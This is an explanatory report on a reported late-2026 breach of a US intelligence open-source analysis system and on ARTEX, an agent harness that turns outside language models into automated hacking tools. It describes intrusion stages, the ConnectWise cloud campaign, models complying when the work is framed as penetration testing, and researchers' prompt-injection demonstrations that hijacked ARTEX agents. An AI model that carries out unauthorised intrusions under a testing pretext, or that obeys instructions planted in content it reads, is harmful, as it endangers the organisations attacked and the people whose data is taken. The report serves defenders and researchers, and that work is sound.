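# The November 2026 breach of a US intelligence open-source analysis system and the ARTEX AI hacking tool

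## What happened and what has been confirmed

On 24 November 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified computer system that US spy agencies use to analyse public and commercial data. The article named the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). Some of the newspaper's sources believed that the hackers had used an AI tool called ARTEX. A Chinese engineer released ARTEX in July 2026 to help organisations test their defences, and hackers have since adapted it to automate break-ins. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) reprints the article in full. On 4 December the New York Times reported that officials were now quite confident that the hackers had links to China, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked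 hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). No agency has said this publicly.

Nearly everything known about the intrusion comes from people whom reporters did not name, so it matters who made each claim. An agency can be held to a statement it issues. An unnamed person may be as well informed as a spokesperson, but readers cannot tell how much that person saw firsthand and how much came from others. Outside researchers infer what happened in a particular break-in from digital traces and their knowledge of a tool, so even their well-supported conclusions are not direct evidence.

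### The agencies and the system

The CIA gathers intelligence abroad, much of it from human sources, and writes analysis for the president and other policymakers. ODNI coordinates and oversees the US intelligence agencies, of which there are 17 according to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads ODNI. NGA makes maps and analyses satellite and aerial imagery, and it is part of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

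Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence from material that anyone can read or buy. Cooper (2026), in *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*, lists the internet, commercial satellites and private data brokers as sources, and the New York Times adds social media and commercial data sets. The term is unrelated to open-source software, whose code anyone may copy and change. The two are easy to confuse here because the hackers are thought to have used a tool with public code against a system that sifts public material.

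The US government classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to the harm that disclosure could do to national security. Agencies keep classified material on separate networks, with their own machines, encrypted links and no ordinary connection to the internet. Data moves between these networks and unclassified ones only through controlled gateways, or on storage devices that staff carry under set rules. A hacker inside an unclassified system would therefore need a second break-in, or somebody's mistake, to reach classified files. An OSINT system cannot be isolated in the same way. Ben Bernstein, who manages cybersecurity advisers at the security company Huntress, told the trade publication CyberScoop that such networks are hard to secure because their work requires them to stay open to the public internet (Starks, 2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers,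 affecting CIA, ODNI*).

### The AI terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text to write, reason and produce computer commands. By itself, it only produces text. An agent is an LLM connected to software tools that run its commands and return the results, which it uses to choose the next step towards its goal.

Penetration testing means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The tester looks for machines that respond, identifies the software they run, and tries known flaws until one gives access. An intruder takes the same steps without permission. Much of this work is repetitive, which suits AI agents, and ARTEX uses them for many of the steps. It has no LLM of its own and relies on outside models, according to an FBI advisory described in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026).

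Since an executive order of September 2026, US federal agencies have used the term "super intelligence" (SI) for all AI, including everyday chatbots and tools like ARTEX. In official US documents, the term therefore does not mean AI beyond human ability.

### Timeline

- July 2026: A Chinese engineer makes ARTEX publicly available as an aid to cyberdefence.
- October: The developer takes the public code down. Copies and modified versions stay in circulation, the FBI says.
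- 13 November: The FBI warns that malicious actors have turned ARTEX into a weapon, eleven days before news of the breach, by the count in Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI*.
- Week of 16 November: Hackers breach the CIA, ODNI and the FBI on a single day, according to several Fox News sources whom Inquisitr cites.
- Same week: The Agriculture Department discovers a cybersecurity incident that leads to some of its internal applications going offline.
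- Same week: The internal classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, is down for days. Officials say the cause was not a cyberattack.
- Same week: President Donald Trump fires the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Clayton takes over the post on an acting basis.
- 21 November: Trump, by phone to Fox News, appears to confirm that hackers got into the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database that police forces across the country share.
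- 22 November: Clayton says on television that breaches happen often and that the FBI incident is no cause for alarm.
- 24 November: The New York Times reports the breach of the analysis system. The Associated Press, CyberScoop and Nextgov, a publication on federal technology, follow the same afternoon with sources of their own.
- By 25 November: FinCEN, the Treasury Department's financial-crimes bureau, takes systems offline after a cyber incident, according to a report in The Record to which ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) links.
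- 4 December: The New York Times reports that officials are quite confident China-linked hackers broke into the analysis system.
- 5 December: The FBI warns of AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, as Newsweek reported in "FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks" (2026).

The break-in itself has only one entry in this list, and that entry is second-hand.

### The report of 24 November

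Dustin Volz, Tyler Pager and Julian E. Barnes wrote the first New York Times article. Its main claim was that the CIA and at least two other spy agencies had recently discovered a breach that exposed some of their unclassified information. The reporters attributed this to an unspecified number of anonymous sources, including US officials and other people familiar with the matter. Several of the more specific claims come from fewer sources.

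| Claim in the article | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|
| Hackers got into an OSINT analysis system, and some unclassified information was open to them | US officials and other people familiar with the matter, number not given |
| Classified material was not in danger | The same group |
| The breach affected ODNI and NGA as well as the CIA | Two people |
| The problem was over | One of those two |
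| The hackers used ARTEX | "Some" of the people |
| China may be responsible | Two people, who cited early signs |
| Critical capabilities suffered no disruption | An ODNI official |

The use of ARTEX was among the early signs that pointed the two people towards China, so if the tool was misidentified, there is less reason to suspect China. The reporters did not explain how anyone had recognised ARTEX, whether from files on the system, network addresses or the style of the attack. They also wrote that investigators did not know who was responsible.

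The article described information as exposed and compromised, which leaves open whether the hackers copied any of it. It referred to "intrusions" in the plural and to one analysis system, but elsewhere said more cautiously that a hacker appeared to have gained access to at least one government system.

The article seems to have changed during the day. Backus and Miller (2026), in *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech*, summarised it for Newsweek that afternoon as a report about the CIA and ODNI, with a further line that other government agencies were also believed to have had information exposed. The later text in The Straits Times names NGA in place of that line. This probably explains why so many headlines from 24 November mention two agencies rather than three. It also means the vaguer early line should not count as evidence of victims beyond NGA.

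### What the other newsrooms confirmed

Within hours, three other newsrooms found sources who backed the story. Cooper, reporting for the Associated Press, cited one source, who was not authorised to speak by name. The source said that a cyberattack had breached an unclassified CIA system for open-source intelligence, that no classified information was involved and that the issue had been resolved. Cooper added that it was unclear who the hackers were or what information they had compromised.

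In Nextgov, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that one person familiar with the matter confirmed the breach and that a second person said the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems. According to Bureau of AI, Nextgov also reported that the hackers were believed to have used ARTEX. ThreatRoundup listed the ARTEX claim as unconfirmed and noted that neither the CIA nor ODNI had endorsed it.

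CyberScoop's confirmation is the one most likely to mislead. Starks wrote that CyberScoop had confirmed the incident, based on a single unnamed source. Neither the CIA nor ODNI confirmed it to CyberScoop, although the article's online summary line states that they "confirmed a data breach". The CIA declined to comment, and ODNI had not replied by publication. The source acknowledged a disruption, described the exposure as limited and said that "no other systems are currently at risk". The source also spoke of "our classified networks", which suggests somebody inside the government rather than a contractor or a congressional aide, though the article does not say.

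These confirmations make it very unlikely that the New York Times was wrong about the basic event. They add less on the details, because nobody outside the newsrooms knows whether the sources were different people. The accounts closely resemble one another (unclassified, limited, resolved), and a handful of officials who had agreed on what to say could have produced all of them. According to Inquisitr, CNN reported the same day that it did not yet know when the hack had taken place or whether it was over. The Associated Press, Nextgov and the New York Times each had one source who said the hack was over.

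### What the agencies said

ODNI came closest to making a statement. An official there, whom no outlet named, said, "There have been no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems." KIRO 7's *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (2026) quoted the sentence, while the New York Times paraphrased only the part about critical capabilities. The assurance covers only whether important systems kept working and whether classified ones were touched, and hackers can read a great deal on an unclassified system without interrupting anything. The official neither confirmed nor denied in that sentence that a breach had taken place.

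The CIA declined to comment to the New York Times, CyberScoop and CNN. However, an unnamed CIA official acknowledged "a disruption to an unclassified network" to the Washington Examiner, adding that the problem was over and had not reached classified systems. Inquisitr, whose newsroom produces its stories with AI tools, relays the quotation. If the quotation is accurate, it is the nearest thing to an admission from the agency, which made no formal comment. Like the ODNI official, the CIA official spoke of disruption. In the sentences that the press quoted, neither official used the word "breach" or "hack", or mentioned ARTEX or China.

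NGA did not respond to the New York Times, so the only evidence that the breach affected it comes from the newspaper's two anonymous sources. Two Pentagon officials told Fox News that the Department of War, which includes NGA, had not suffered a breach. Both accounts could be true if another agency runs the analysis system and NGA is only one of its users, because NGA's information could then have been exposed without anyone entering a Pentagon network. No official has offered this explanation, and the Pentagon officials may not have been thinking of NGA.

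The FBI referred Newsweek's questions to the CIA, which had not answered when Newsweek published its article. In December, when the New York Times reported a firmer suspicion of China, the CIA declined to comment, and the FBI and the Agriculture Department did not reply.

### What is not public

The New York Times reported only that the agencies had "recently" discovered the breach. Fox News's sources said the CIA, ODNI and the FBI were all breached on one day in the week of 16 November, whereas The Independent, according to Inquisitr, reported that the CIA was hacked shortly after the FBI. Neither account establishes when the hackers first got in, because officials may have been describing the day someone noticed the breaches.

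According to ThreatRoundup, as of 25 November nobody had published how the hackers got in, which software flaw they used, if any, or any indicators of compromise (traces, such as network addresses or file names, that point to a particular intruder or tool). Constantin explains that ARTEX typically launches many attacks on known flaws that its targets' owners have not yet repaired. An unrepaired flaw is therefore a reasonable guess for how the hackers entered the analysis system, but it is only a guess.

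It is unclear how long the hackers stayed, because no date of entry or removal is available. The sources who called the matter resolved by 24 November did not say whether they meant that the hackers were out, that the system was running again, or both.

The December reporting adds little about what the hackers copied, if anything. Infobae's *Con la ayuda de la inteligencia artificial, China habría hackeado varias agencias* (2026), a Spanish translation of the 4 December article, still describes the extent of the breaches as unclear. It also refers to "redes confidenciales" (confidential networks) at the CIA and FBI, but the phrase is probably a loose translation of "sensitive". It is not good evidence that the hackers reached classified systems, since Inquisitr's summary of the same article calls the CIA's system unclassified.

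Reporters have not identified the system's name or who runs it, and have described it by what it does and who uses it. Without the name, it is harder for people outside government to look for contracts, suppliers and technical documents that might show what software the system runs and what data it holds.

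## How ARTEX works

ARTEX is software that turns an outside LLM into a hacking tool. Engineers call such software a harness. It gives the model a goal, a set of hacking tools and a running record of what has happened. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compared the model to a car's engine and the harness to the body, frame and wheels.

No technical account of the November breach is available, so the evidence on how ARTEX behaves comes from other break-ins and from researchers who examined the software or saw inside attackers' installations.

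### From a goal to a command

The operator states a goal in ordinary language through a web console. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the software turns that goal into machine commands, which specialised agents carry out with little further human input. *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (Faisal, 2026) describes "planner" agents, which break the attack into steps whose success the software can check, and "worker" agents, which pick a tool for each step and report back.

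Each step runs as a loop. Suppose a worker agent has to examine a supplier's login page. ARTEX sends the LLM a description of the task and whatever the agents have learned about the page, and the LLM replies with an action, such as identifying the page's software. An ordinary scanning program does the checking. ARTEX then sends the program's output to the LLM as text and requests the next action. If the software is an old version with a known flaw, the LLM may suggest trying that flaw. If the attempt fails, ARTEX includes the error message in the next request, and the LLM may suggest a variation or a different route.

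A conventional scanner also makes thousands of attempts without a human at the keyboard, but it follows a fixed list. An LLM can read an unfamiliar page or error message and choose a next step that fits it. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* attributes the results of ARTEX and similar tools to the number and breadth of their attempts, including follow-up requests that change as the work goes on. Microsoft reported on 25 November that ARTEX relies on common penetration-testing tools and introduces no new methods of attack (quoted in Greig, 2026).

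The agents can also build on one another's work. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises CrowdStrike's study of a campaign in which one operator directed a hierarchy of agents against more than 200 organisations. The agents shared information about the state of the attack and switched paths when blocked.

Accounts differ on how much the human operator does. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), based partly on what the security company saw inside attackers' consoles, found that operators could set an objective and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little further input. The operator in CrowdStrike's study was more active, directing many break-ins at once. Both could be typical, since the software lets an operator leave it running, but someone who wants a particular organisation's data has reason to keep watching and redirect the agents when they stray from that goal.

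### The models it connects to

ARTEX can work with almost any LLM. The FBI names Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, xAI's Grok, and the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Chinese models were the most common on the installations that attackers controlled, and DeepSeek's Flash family dominated. The FBI says this is because the Flash models are capable enough, cost relatively little, and showed no observable guardrails when the operator presented the work as penetration testing.

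Cost matters more here than for a chatbot because a harness has to resend much of its record each time it requests another action, and providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. According to Trent, the agents in one intrusion that CrowdStrike studied used roughly 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone. At that volume, each extra dollar per million tokens would add about $1,400 to the cost of planning one intrusion.

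The guardrails are missing partly because of the tool's purpose. A professional tester and a criminal can send an LLM the same request, and the model has no access to the contract that authorizes the tester's work. A developer can train a model to refuse such requests or ask for evidence of permission, but this annoys legitimate testers. The FBI found that the Flash models did not visibly do either.

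That finding comes from installations that researchers managed to inspect. Operators who hide their installations better may prefer other models, so the finding is weak evidence of which models a skilled intelligence service would use.

Some attackers combine several models. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) summarises what the security company Zscaler found in the workspace of a Chinese-speaking operator behind break-ins at South Korean banks. The operator ran ARTEX alongside coding tools from American companies. The operator used DeepSeek for the first pass at a target, then told GLM to look for gaps in DeepSeek's work.

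The choice of model affects who can interrupt an attack. A company that sells access to its LLM can close a hacker's account. But Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, points out that this does not stop attackers who download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its internal parameters, and run it on their own machines. He argues that the ARTEX campaigns up to October needed only mid-range models of this kind. Other attackers still depend on commercial providers, though they don't always pay for the access themselves. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that Amazon discovered an operation that stole keys to AI services and used them to run models that searched for more keys. Providers could have slowed that operation by cancelling the stolen keys.

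### The stages of an intrusion

The FBI's alert of 13 November groups the actions of ARTEX agents by stage of attack, following ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. The examples come from different victims, so the sequence that follows combines several break-ins.

It starts with a survey of the target. In some cloud attacks, the agents already had a stolen credential and tested which actions it allowed, with each check taking less than a second. A human can do the same, but the work is dull and easy to leave unfinished.

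Break-ins often relied on careless mistakes. The FBI's examples include websites whose developers had left an administrator's password in the code sent to every visitor's browser. Few visitors look at that code, but an AI agent can search all of it.

Once inside, the agents secured a foothold, a way back in that would still work if the owner fixed the original mistake, for example by removing an exposed password. They often used a web shell, a small page hidden on the victim's server that lets the intruder send it commands.

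The agents next tried to gain greater privileges. When a user logs in, many systems issue a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is on later visits. In one of the FBI's examples, the agents forged an administrator's token using authentication keys that the owner had failed to replace. The system then treated the intruder as an administrator.

Once inside networks, the agents also listed more than 110,000 entries in Active Directory, the Windows register of an organisation's users and machines, and noted which Windows computers lacked CrowdStrike's security software.

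The FBI records a clear failure at the stage where the agents tried to move to other machines. They tried to reach domain controllers, which are the most valuable machines on a Windows network because they decide who may log in across it. The agents used at least four methods, most of which reuse or relay somebody else's login credentials. Endpoint protection, software on each computer that detects and stops such behaviour, blocked them. Agents might get round this obstacle by using the inventory of unprotected computers, and CrowdStrike did see agents deliberately avoid protected machines, according to Trent. An organisation that protects nearly all of its computers may therefore still be vulnerable through the few it missed.

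The last stage is theft. In the South Korean cases, as Vehent recounts them from local reporting, the attackers found parts of banking services that returned sensitive customer details. They changed the identifier in each request to learn which records existed, then repeated the requests in bulk. The requests looked ordinary, and the services did not check whether the sender was entitled to the data. Agents also steal material that helps with later attacks. Ofonagoro (2026), in *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates*, reports Check Point's finding that criminals used ARTEX to take signing certificates, which identify the publisher of a piece of software. A thief with one can make malicious software look like a trusted company's product.

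### Neglected systems and small faults

The FBI says that ARTEX excels at finding weaknesses in systems that get less security attention than an organisation's main applications. The FBI's examples include portals for partners and suppliers, the servers behind mobile apps, staff applications, sales-support systems and old services that nobody has switched off.

The tool does not need unusual capabilities to do this. Human attackers have limited time and tend to spend it on the most promising targets. Defenders know this, so they concentrate on the same targets. A forgotten supplier portal used to be fairly safe because attackers had little interest in it. Agents can examine every system an organisation exposes to the internet with little effort, including the forgotten ones, which are the most likely to have old flaws.

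Peripheral systems also tend to be connected to more important ones. A supplier portal may share a login system with the rest of the company or hold a credential for a central database. According to the FBI, AI agents can map such relationships between organisations and use a weaker supplier to break into a better-defended customer. The analysis system takes in data from outside companies, so it may well have such connections, although no source has said that the hackers used one.

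Small faults can add up in a similar way. A web application might have a flaw in how it reads documents that lets an outsider make its server fetch information from inside the network. This alone might expose little of value, but a cloud server can often look up its own temporary credentials, and the flaw may let the outsider read those too. If the application is a minor one, its credentials carry few rights. But if one of those is the right to start new machines, and nobody has limited what a new machine may do, the intruder can start one with an administrator's powers. The FBI reports AI agents carrying out steps like these, though it does not say that they all occurred in one attack.

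A security team that reviewed these faults separately might rate each one as minor and put off the repairs. Finding a combination of faults that works takes more patience than brilliance, because most combinations fail. An LLM that reads each result and proposes another attempt can easily work through many failures. The FBI is mainly concerned that ARTEX saves time in linking techniques together. Some intruders went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access (administrator-level control) in under three hours.

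### Microsoft's cloud case

The three-hour figure comes from Microsoft, which on 21 October published the most detailed account of ARTEX's use against cloud services. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes attacks on customers of ConnectWise, which sells IT management software. Microsoft attributed the attacks to a group it calls Storm-0940, which it considers aligned with the Chinese state.

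The group began with password spraying, in which an attacker tries likely passwords on many accounts. Between 10 and 14 October, it targeted 327 accounts at eight organisations and failed to log in more than 151,000 times, according to *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026). IntelFusions adds that no attempt succeeded. This was partly because nearly 98% of the responses were lockouts, a figure quoted in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026). Microsoft's systems had already frozen the accounts after repeated failures, so only a little over 3,000 attempts could have tested a password.

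The group's next approach did not require users' passwords. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service copies customers' data from Microsoft 365, so it needs standing permission to enter each customer's tenant, the customer's own partition of Microsoft's cloud. Storm-0940 obtained credentials that the service uses to prove its identity, and could then sign in as the service. Kapko, Greig and IntelFusions do not explain how the group obtained the credentials, so it is unclear whether ARTEX played any part in the theft.

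The group used the credentials with ARTEX to reach more than 2,250 tenants. In some tenants, the agents explored the customer's directory, changed the credentials of applications, and altered user groups and privileged roles. The changed credentials can work as a back door. If an agent adds a credential to another application in the tenant, disabling the ConnectWise connection does not remove it, so the customer has to find it separately.

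The case closely fits the general pattern. Storm-0940 got in through a supplier's backup tool, which few customers would have considered a way in, and it didn't need an unknown software flaw. IntelFusions notes that the group had for years added credentials to existing applications to keep its access to victims' cloud accounts. ARTEX let it do this in far more places at once.

Microsoft wrote that the group reached the 2,250 tenants "at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute". Kapko gives the same figure as the peak rate of failed logins during the password spraying, which involved only eight organisations, so it probably does not measure how fast the agents got into ConnectWise's customers. The group also did not necessarily steal from every tenant it reached. Microsoft did not say how many customers the group compromised, and it warned that a successful sign-in does not prove that anyone viewed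 or took data. It acknowledged that most of the group's targeting failed, although Storm-0940 gained lasting privileged access at many organisations.

A month later, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) described several state-backed groups using the tool in much the same way, to speed up their existing work of surveying networks, attacking credentials and exploiting web applications.

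### Flaws in ARTEX itself

The loop that makes ARTEX useful also makes it vulnerable, because the LLM has to read text controlled by the target's owner to choose its next action. LLMs do not reliably distinguish information to analyse from instructions to follow. Planting instructions in material that a model will read is called prompt injection, and researchers at the Danish security company Baldur showed in late November that it works against ARTEX.

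*You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now?* (Landymore, 2026) describes two of the researchers' demonstrations. In the first, they set up a web address that appeared to belong to their company but led any visitor back to the visitor's own computer. ARTEX found the address and began building tools to scan it, so it was attacking the machine it ran on and using up tokens that a real attacker would have had to pay for.

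In the second demonstration, the researchers left a note in their website's code that seemed to reveal valuable keys by accident and led to a malicious file. The LLM at first showed signs of recognising a trap. The researchers then made the file tedious to inspect, with error messages and a long series of preliminary steps, and the agent ran it without checking. This gave them remote control of the computer running ARTEX. Because ARTEX does not run in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what a program can touch, they could access everything else on the machine.

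*ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* (Jungco, 2026) also reported on security flaws in the tool in early December. TrustedSec had warned in November that running this kind of framework creates an attack surface of its own, so a company that tests its defences with ARTEX may be giving outsiders another way in.

These tricks are not a reliable defence. Baldur attacked its own copy of the tool, and a different LLM might have been harder to fool. Anyone who maintains a modified version could add a sandbox, which would limit the damage but not stop the deception. The first trick only wastes an attacker's time and money, and an operator watching the console could notice it and redirect the agents.

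Attackers' poor security has been more useful to investigators. Check Point saw how criminals used the tool by gaining a view inside their consoles, and more than 1,600 consoles were open to the public internet in early November. In the South Korean cases, according to Vehent, CrowdStrike identified ARTEX from configuration files and session histories that it recovered from the attackers' machines. Such records are much better evidence of ARTEX than the style of an attack, since other harnesses can run the same common tools at a similar pace.

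## How ARTEX spread and what the FBI warned on 13 November

An account called "Autumn-27" published ARTEX in July 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. According to the FBI, the project had an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, which work like public bookmarks, within ten weeks. Greig puts the release in August. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, ten weeks after 30 July, so the two release dates may differ by only a few days.

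Greig reports that the Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. Cox (2026) used only the account name in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* and noted that its owner writes in Chinese. Neither reporter mentions any evidence that Li took part in an attack or worked for the Chinese state.

### The developer's defence

On 8 October, the developer posted a statement on GitHub saying that malicious actors had misused ARTEX. The developer denied any connection with them and called such use "entirely counter to my original intent". The developer also said that ARTEX would become closed-source, meaning that the public could no longer read its code, and would receive no more updates. According to the FBI, the developer had described the tool as meant for authorised testing within defined scopes, which are lists of systems that an owner has agreed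 to let a tester attack.

This is a reasonable defence. Security professionals have published attack tools for decades so that organisations can find their own weaknesses before a criminal does. Cox's example is Metasploit, a long-established public framework for testing defences, which Russian state hackers have also used. ARTEX is dangerous because it keeps working through tedious checks, but a small bank that can't afford a team of testers would want a tool that does this.

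However, anyone who downloaded the tool could ignore the developer's intentions. A built-in safeguard, such as requiring proof of the owner's permission, would have had limited value because users can delete checks from public code. It might still have stopped some of the least skilled users, and the FBI stressed how much ARTEX helps people with little expertise. The withdrawal also came late. According to the FBI's dates, attackers had been using the tool since at least August, though it is unclear when the developer found out.

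### The copies that remained

People who had already downloaded the code kept their copies after it was taken off GitHub. Other users had also made forks, separate copies of a project that they can change and publish themselves. The FBI lists forks, localised versions, archived copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO among the ways to get the tool after 8 October. It does not say who sells ARTEX PRO. The developer is an obvious candidate, having planned a closed-source version, but that is only a guess.

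Cox spoke to two people who still host copies. One, who uses the name Racem, refused to take theirs down because the code is already everywhere. In Racem's view, deleting it would remove a maintained version and its fixes, "not the capability". The other, Jiwoo Jung, is chief technology officer of an AI marketing company. On 3 November a user publicly told Jung that somebody had attacked their service with ARTEX, and asked Jung to take the project down until it had safeguards. Jung kept it up, pointed out that the project's terms permit only authorised use, and suggested working with the police, whom the user had already contacted.

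Racem is right that one deletion would take nothing away from an attacker who already has a copy. But attackers also benefit from maintenance. ARTEX depends on outside LLMs and other programs, and an abandoned copy would probably stop working properly as those changed. A skilled group could repair its own copy, while a less capable criminal might have to give up. The hosts together keep the tool working, even though a deletion by any one of them would change little.

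Jung argues that defenders need to understand tools like ARTEX and have signatures for them, the patterns that security software uses to recognise an attack. Public code makes this easier. For instance, the Danish researchers who found ways to trick ARTEX worked on their own copy. But security companies could also share copies privately, so Jung's argument supports giving researchers the code more than it supports offering it to everyone.

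According to Cox, Google's threat researchers have also seen hackers use frameworks similar to ARTEX, called CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI. Removing ARTEX completely would therefore still have left attackers with alternatives.

### Campaigns before the alert

The best-known early victims were South Korean financial firms. The FBI describes the attackers as financially motivated and says they took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. That number is more informative than most figures about ARTEX because it counts people whose data the attackers took.

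Attackers also used ARTEX against financial institutions in Japan, and Greig writes that the attacks caused national scandals in both countries. The scale in Japan is harder to establish. Nippon.com's "Double Trouble" (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, which is about eight times the daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figure covers every kind of unauthorised access, so it is not a count of ARTEX attacks.

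On 13 November, the day of the FBI's alert, Amazon reported a campaign against cryptocurrency exchanges, in addition to the theft of keys to AI services. The attackers fed live deepfakes into the identity checks that exchanges have to run on their customers. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, concluded that frameworks like ARTEX had moved from experiments to sustained operations with several aims at once.

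CrowdStrike linked the October campaign against more than 200 organisations to a group it calls Vapor Panda, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). The article also reports that Switzerland's national cybersecurity centre has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents, but does not specify how many used ARTEX.

The attack on ConnectWise's backup customers is the best documented. Microsoft says Storm-0940's wider campaign began in September or earlier. Kapko reports that the group turned to ConnectWise on 15 October, after its password spraying failed. According to *Microsoft: Chinese State Actor Used AI to Compromise ConnectWise Tenants* (Coker, 2026), ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity in its network the same day but discovered only on 17 October that an intruder had access to the identities its backup service uses. It then shut down Cloud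 Backup and two other services and began restoring them in phases on 21 October.

Those two days show how defenders can fall behind. ConnectWise had a sign of trouble almost at once, but it still had to work out what the sign meant, which accounts the intruder controlled and what it could safely switch off. Meanwhile, the agents could keep trying to get into customers' systems.

### What the FBI claimed

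The FBI published its warning on Friday 13 November as a FLASH, its format for alerts about current threats, and placed no restrictions on sharing it. The FBI said "a variety of malicious cyber actors" had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations around the world. It listed ten targeted sectors: financial services, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. It did not say how many organisations in each sector the attackers had breached.

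The FBI's official alert takes many of its facts from others. Numbered notes cite outside sources for most of the main claims, and the FBI attributes the console count to "researchers". The alert shows what the FBI was willing to repeat under its own name, but it is weaker as corroboration, because quoting a figure from Microsoft does not independently confirm it.

This matters most for the FBI's claim that some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours. The figure comes only from Microsoft's account of one group, Storm-0940, which has been active since 2021. According to Coker, Microsoft said the group gained such access "often in less than three hours".

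The three-hour figure covers only successful break-ins, not failures such as Storm-0940's password spraying. It measures the time to privileged access, which an intruder may gain before finding or copying anything. Cox goes further than the FBI, writing that ARTEX can complete an entire hack within a few hours. The FBI did not compare the three hours with the time the same group would have needed without AI, so the figure does not show how much faster ARTEX made the group.

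The FBI's point about detection is easier to support, since it fits ConnectWise's experience. The FBI described ARTEX's traffic as "forensically noisy", meaning that the tool leaves many traces and may set off alarms. But it was concerned that the agents could reach their objective before defenders had organised a response.

The FBI also wrote that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. Jung, who distributes the tool and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its danger, agrees that it has lowered the skill required and cut days of work to hours. But Storm-0940 is an experienced group, so the ConnectWise attack is poor evidence of what a beginner can do.

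The alert reached a large audience a few days later, when the FBI's Dallas office shared it on X. Newsweek's *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reported on 17 November that the post had more than five million views. A run of outages at Microsoft, US banks and the Federal Aviation Administration had made many Americans suspect a cyberattack, but officials linked none of them to ARTEX. The FBI said it had issued the alert because people needed to protect themselves as the end of the year approached, and did not mention any particular threat to US intelligence agencies.

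### A changed sentence about ConnectWise

The first version of the FBI's alert overstated the ConnectWise attack. A copy saved on 16 November describes a compromise that "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". Stanton used nearly the same words the next day. But Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a Kansas news site's reprint published on 19 November, refers instead to "attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 downstream tenants".

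The FBI very probably made the change itself. The Hays Post credits the text to the FBI and otherwise reproduces it almost word for word, including stray footnote numbers. A local editor would have had little reason to rewrite one technical phrase. The reprint has no correction notice, and it is unclear whether the FBI announced the change anywhere.

The later wording is accurate. According to Burke (2026) in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, Microsoft's report described attempts to enter the tenants. The security company Huntress saw sign-in activity from the attackers' infrastructure in more than 1,000 tenants. More than 300 of these sign-ins appeared to succeed, but Huntress's Jonathan Semon warned that a recorded success did not always mean access, because in some cases the ConnectWise application was not present.

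Huntress's figures cover only what one company could see, so the real number of compromised tenants could be higher. Dustin Bolander, who runs a company that makes Microsoft 365 management software, told Burke that some customers still do not realise that hackers got in, and that nobody will ever know the full number. He also sells security services and insurance, so he has a commercial interest in people taking the threat seriously, but victims often discover attacks of this kind late.

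### Counting consoles

Researchers can look for ARTEX by scanning the internet for its web console. *ARTEX: Agentic Asbestos* (Lake, 2026) reported on 5 November that Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices, had found exposed copies on 1,465 machines. The FBI put the number at over 1,600 in early November, and Greig credits that figure to Censys too. The difference may come from a later scan, or from counting consoles instead of machines, since one machine can run several.

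A much larger number appeared in December. ThreatRoundup, citing The Hacker News, reports 8,427 consoles in data that web crawlers collected between 1 June and 24 November, but does not say who counted them. Of those consoles, 7,596, or about 90%, first appeared after the developer withdrew the code on 8 October.

The November figures are roughly a snapshot of the consoles online at one time, while the later figure counts every console the crawlers saw over almost six months, including those that ran for a day and then disappeared. The difference therefore doesn't show that the number of consoles grew fivefold within a month. The later figure may also count some operators more than once, because people often run such tools on rented cloud machines and get a new network address each time. The FBI has warned that cloud providers reassign the addresses it lists.

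Still, only 831 consoles appeared before the removal on 8 October, over about ten weeks or slightly more, compared with an average of more than 1,100 a week afterwards. The removal clearly failed to stop the spread. It probably did not cause the increase either, since the attacks in South Korea and on ConnectWise made ARTEX famous that same month. That publicity would have attracted criminals, but also researchers who wanted to examine the tool and companies that wanted to test their own security with it.

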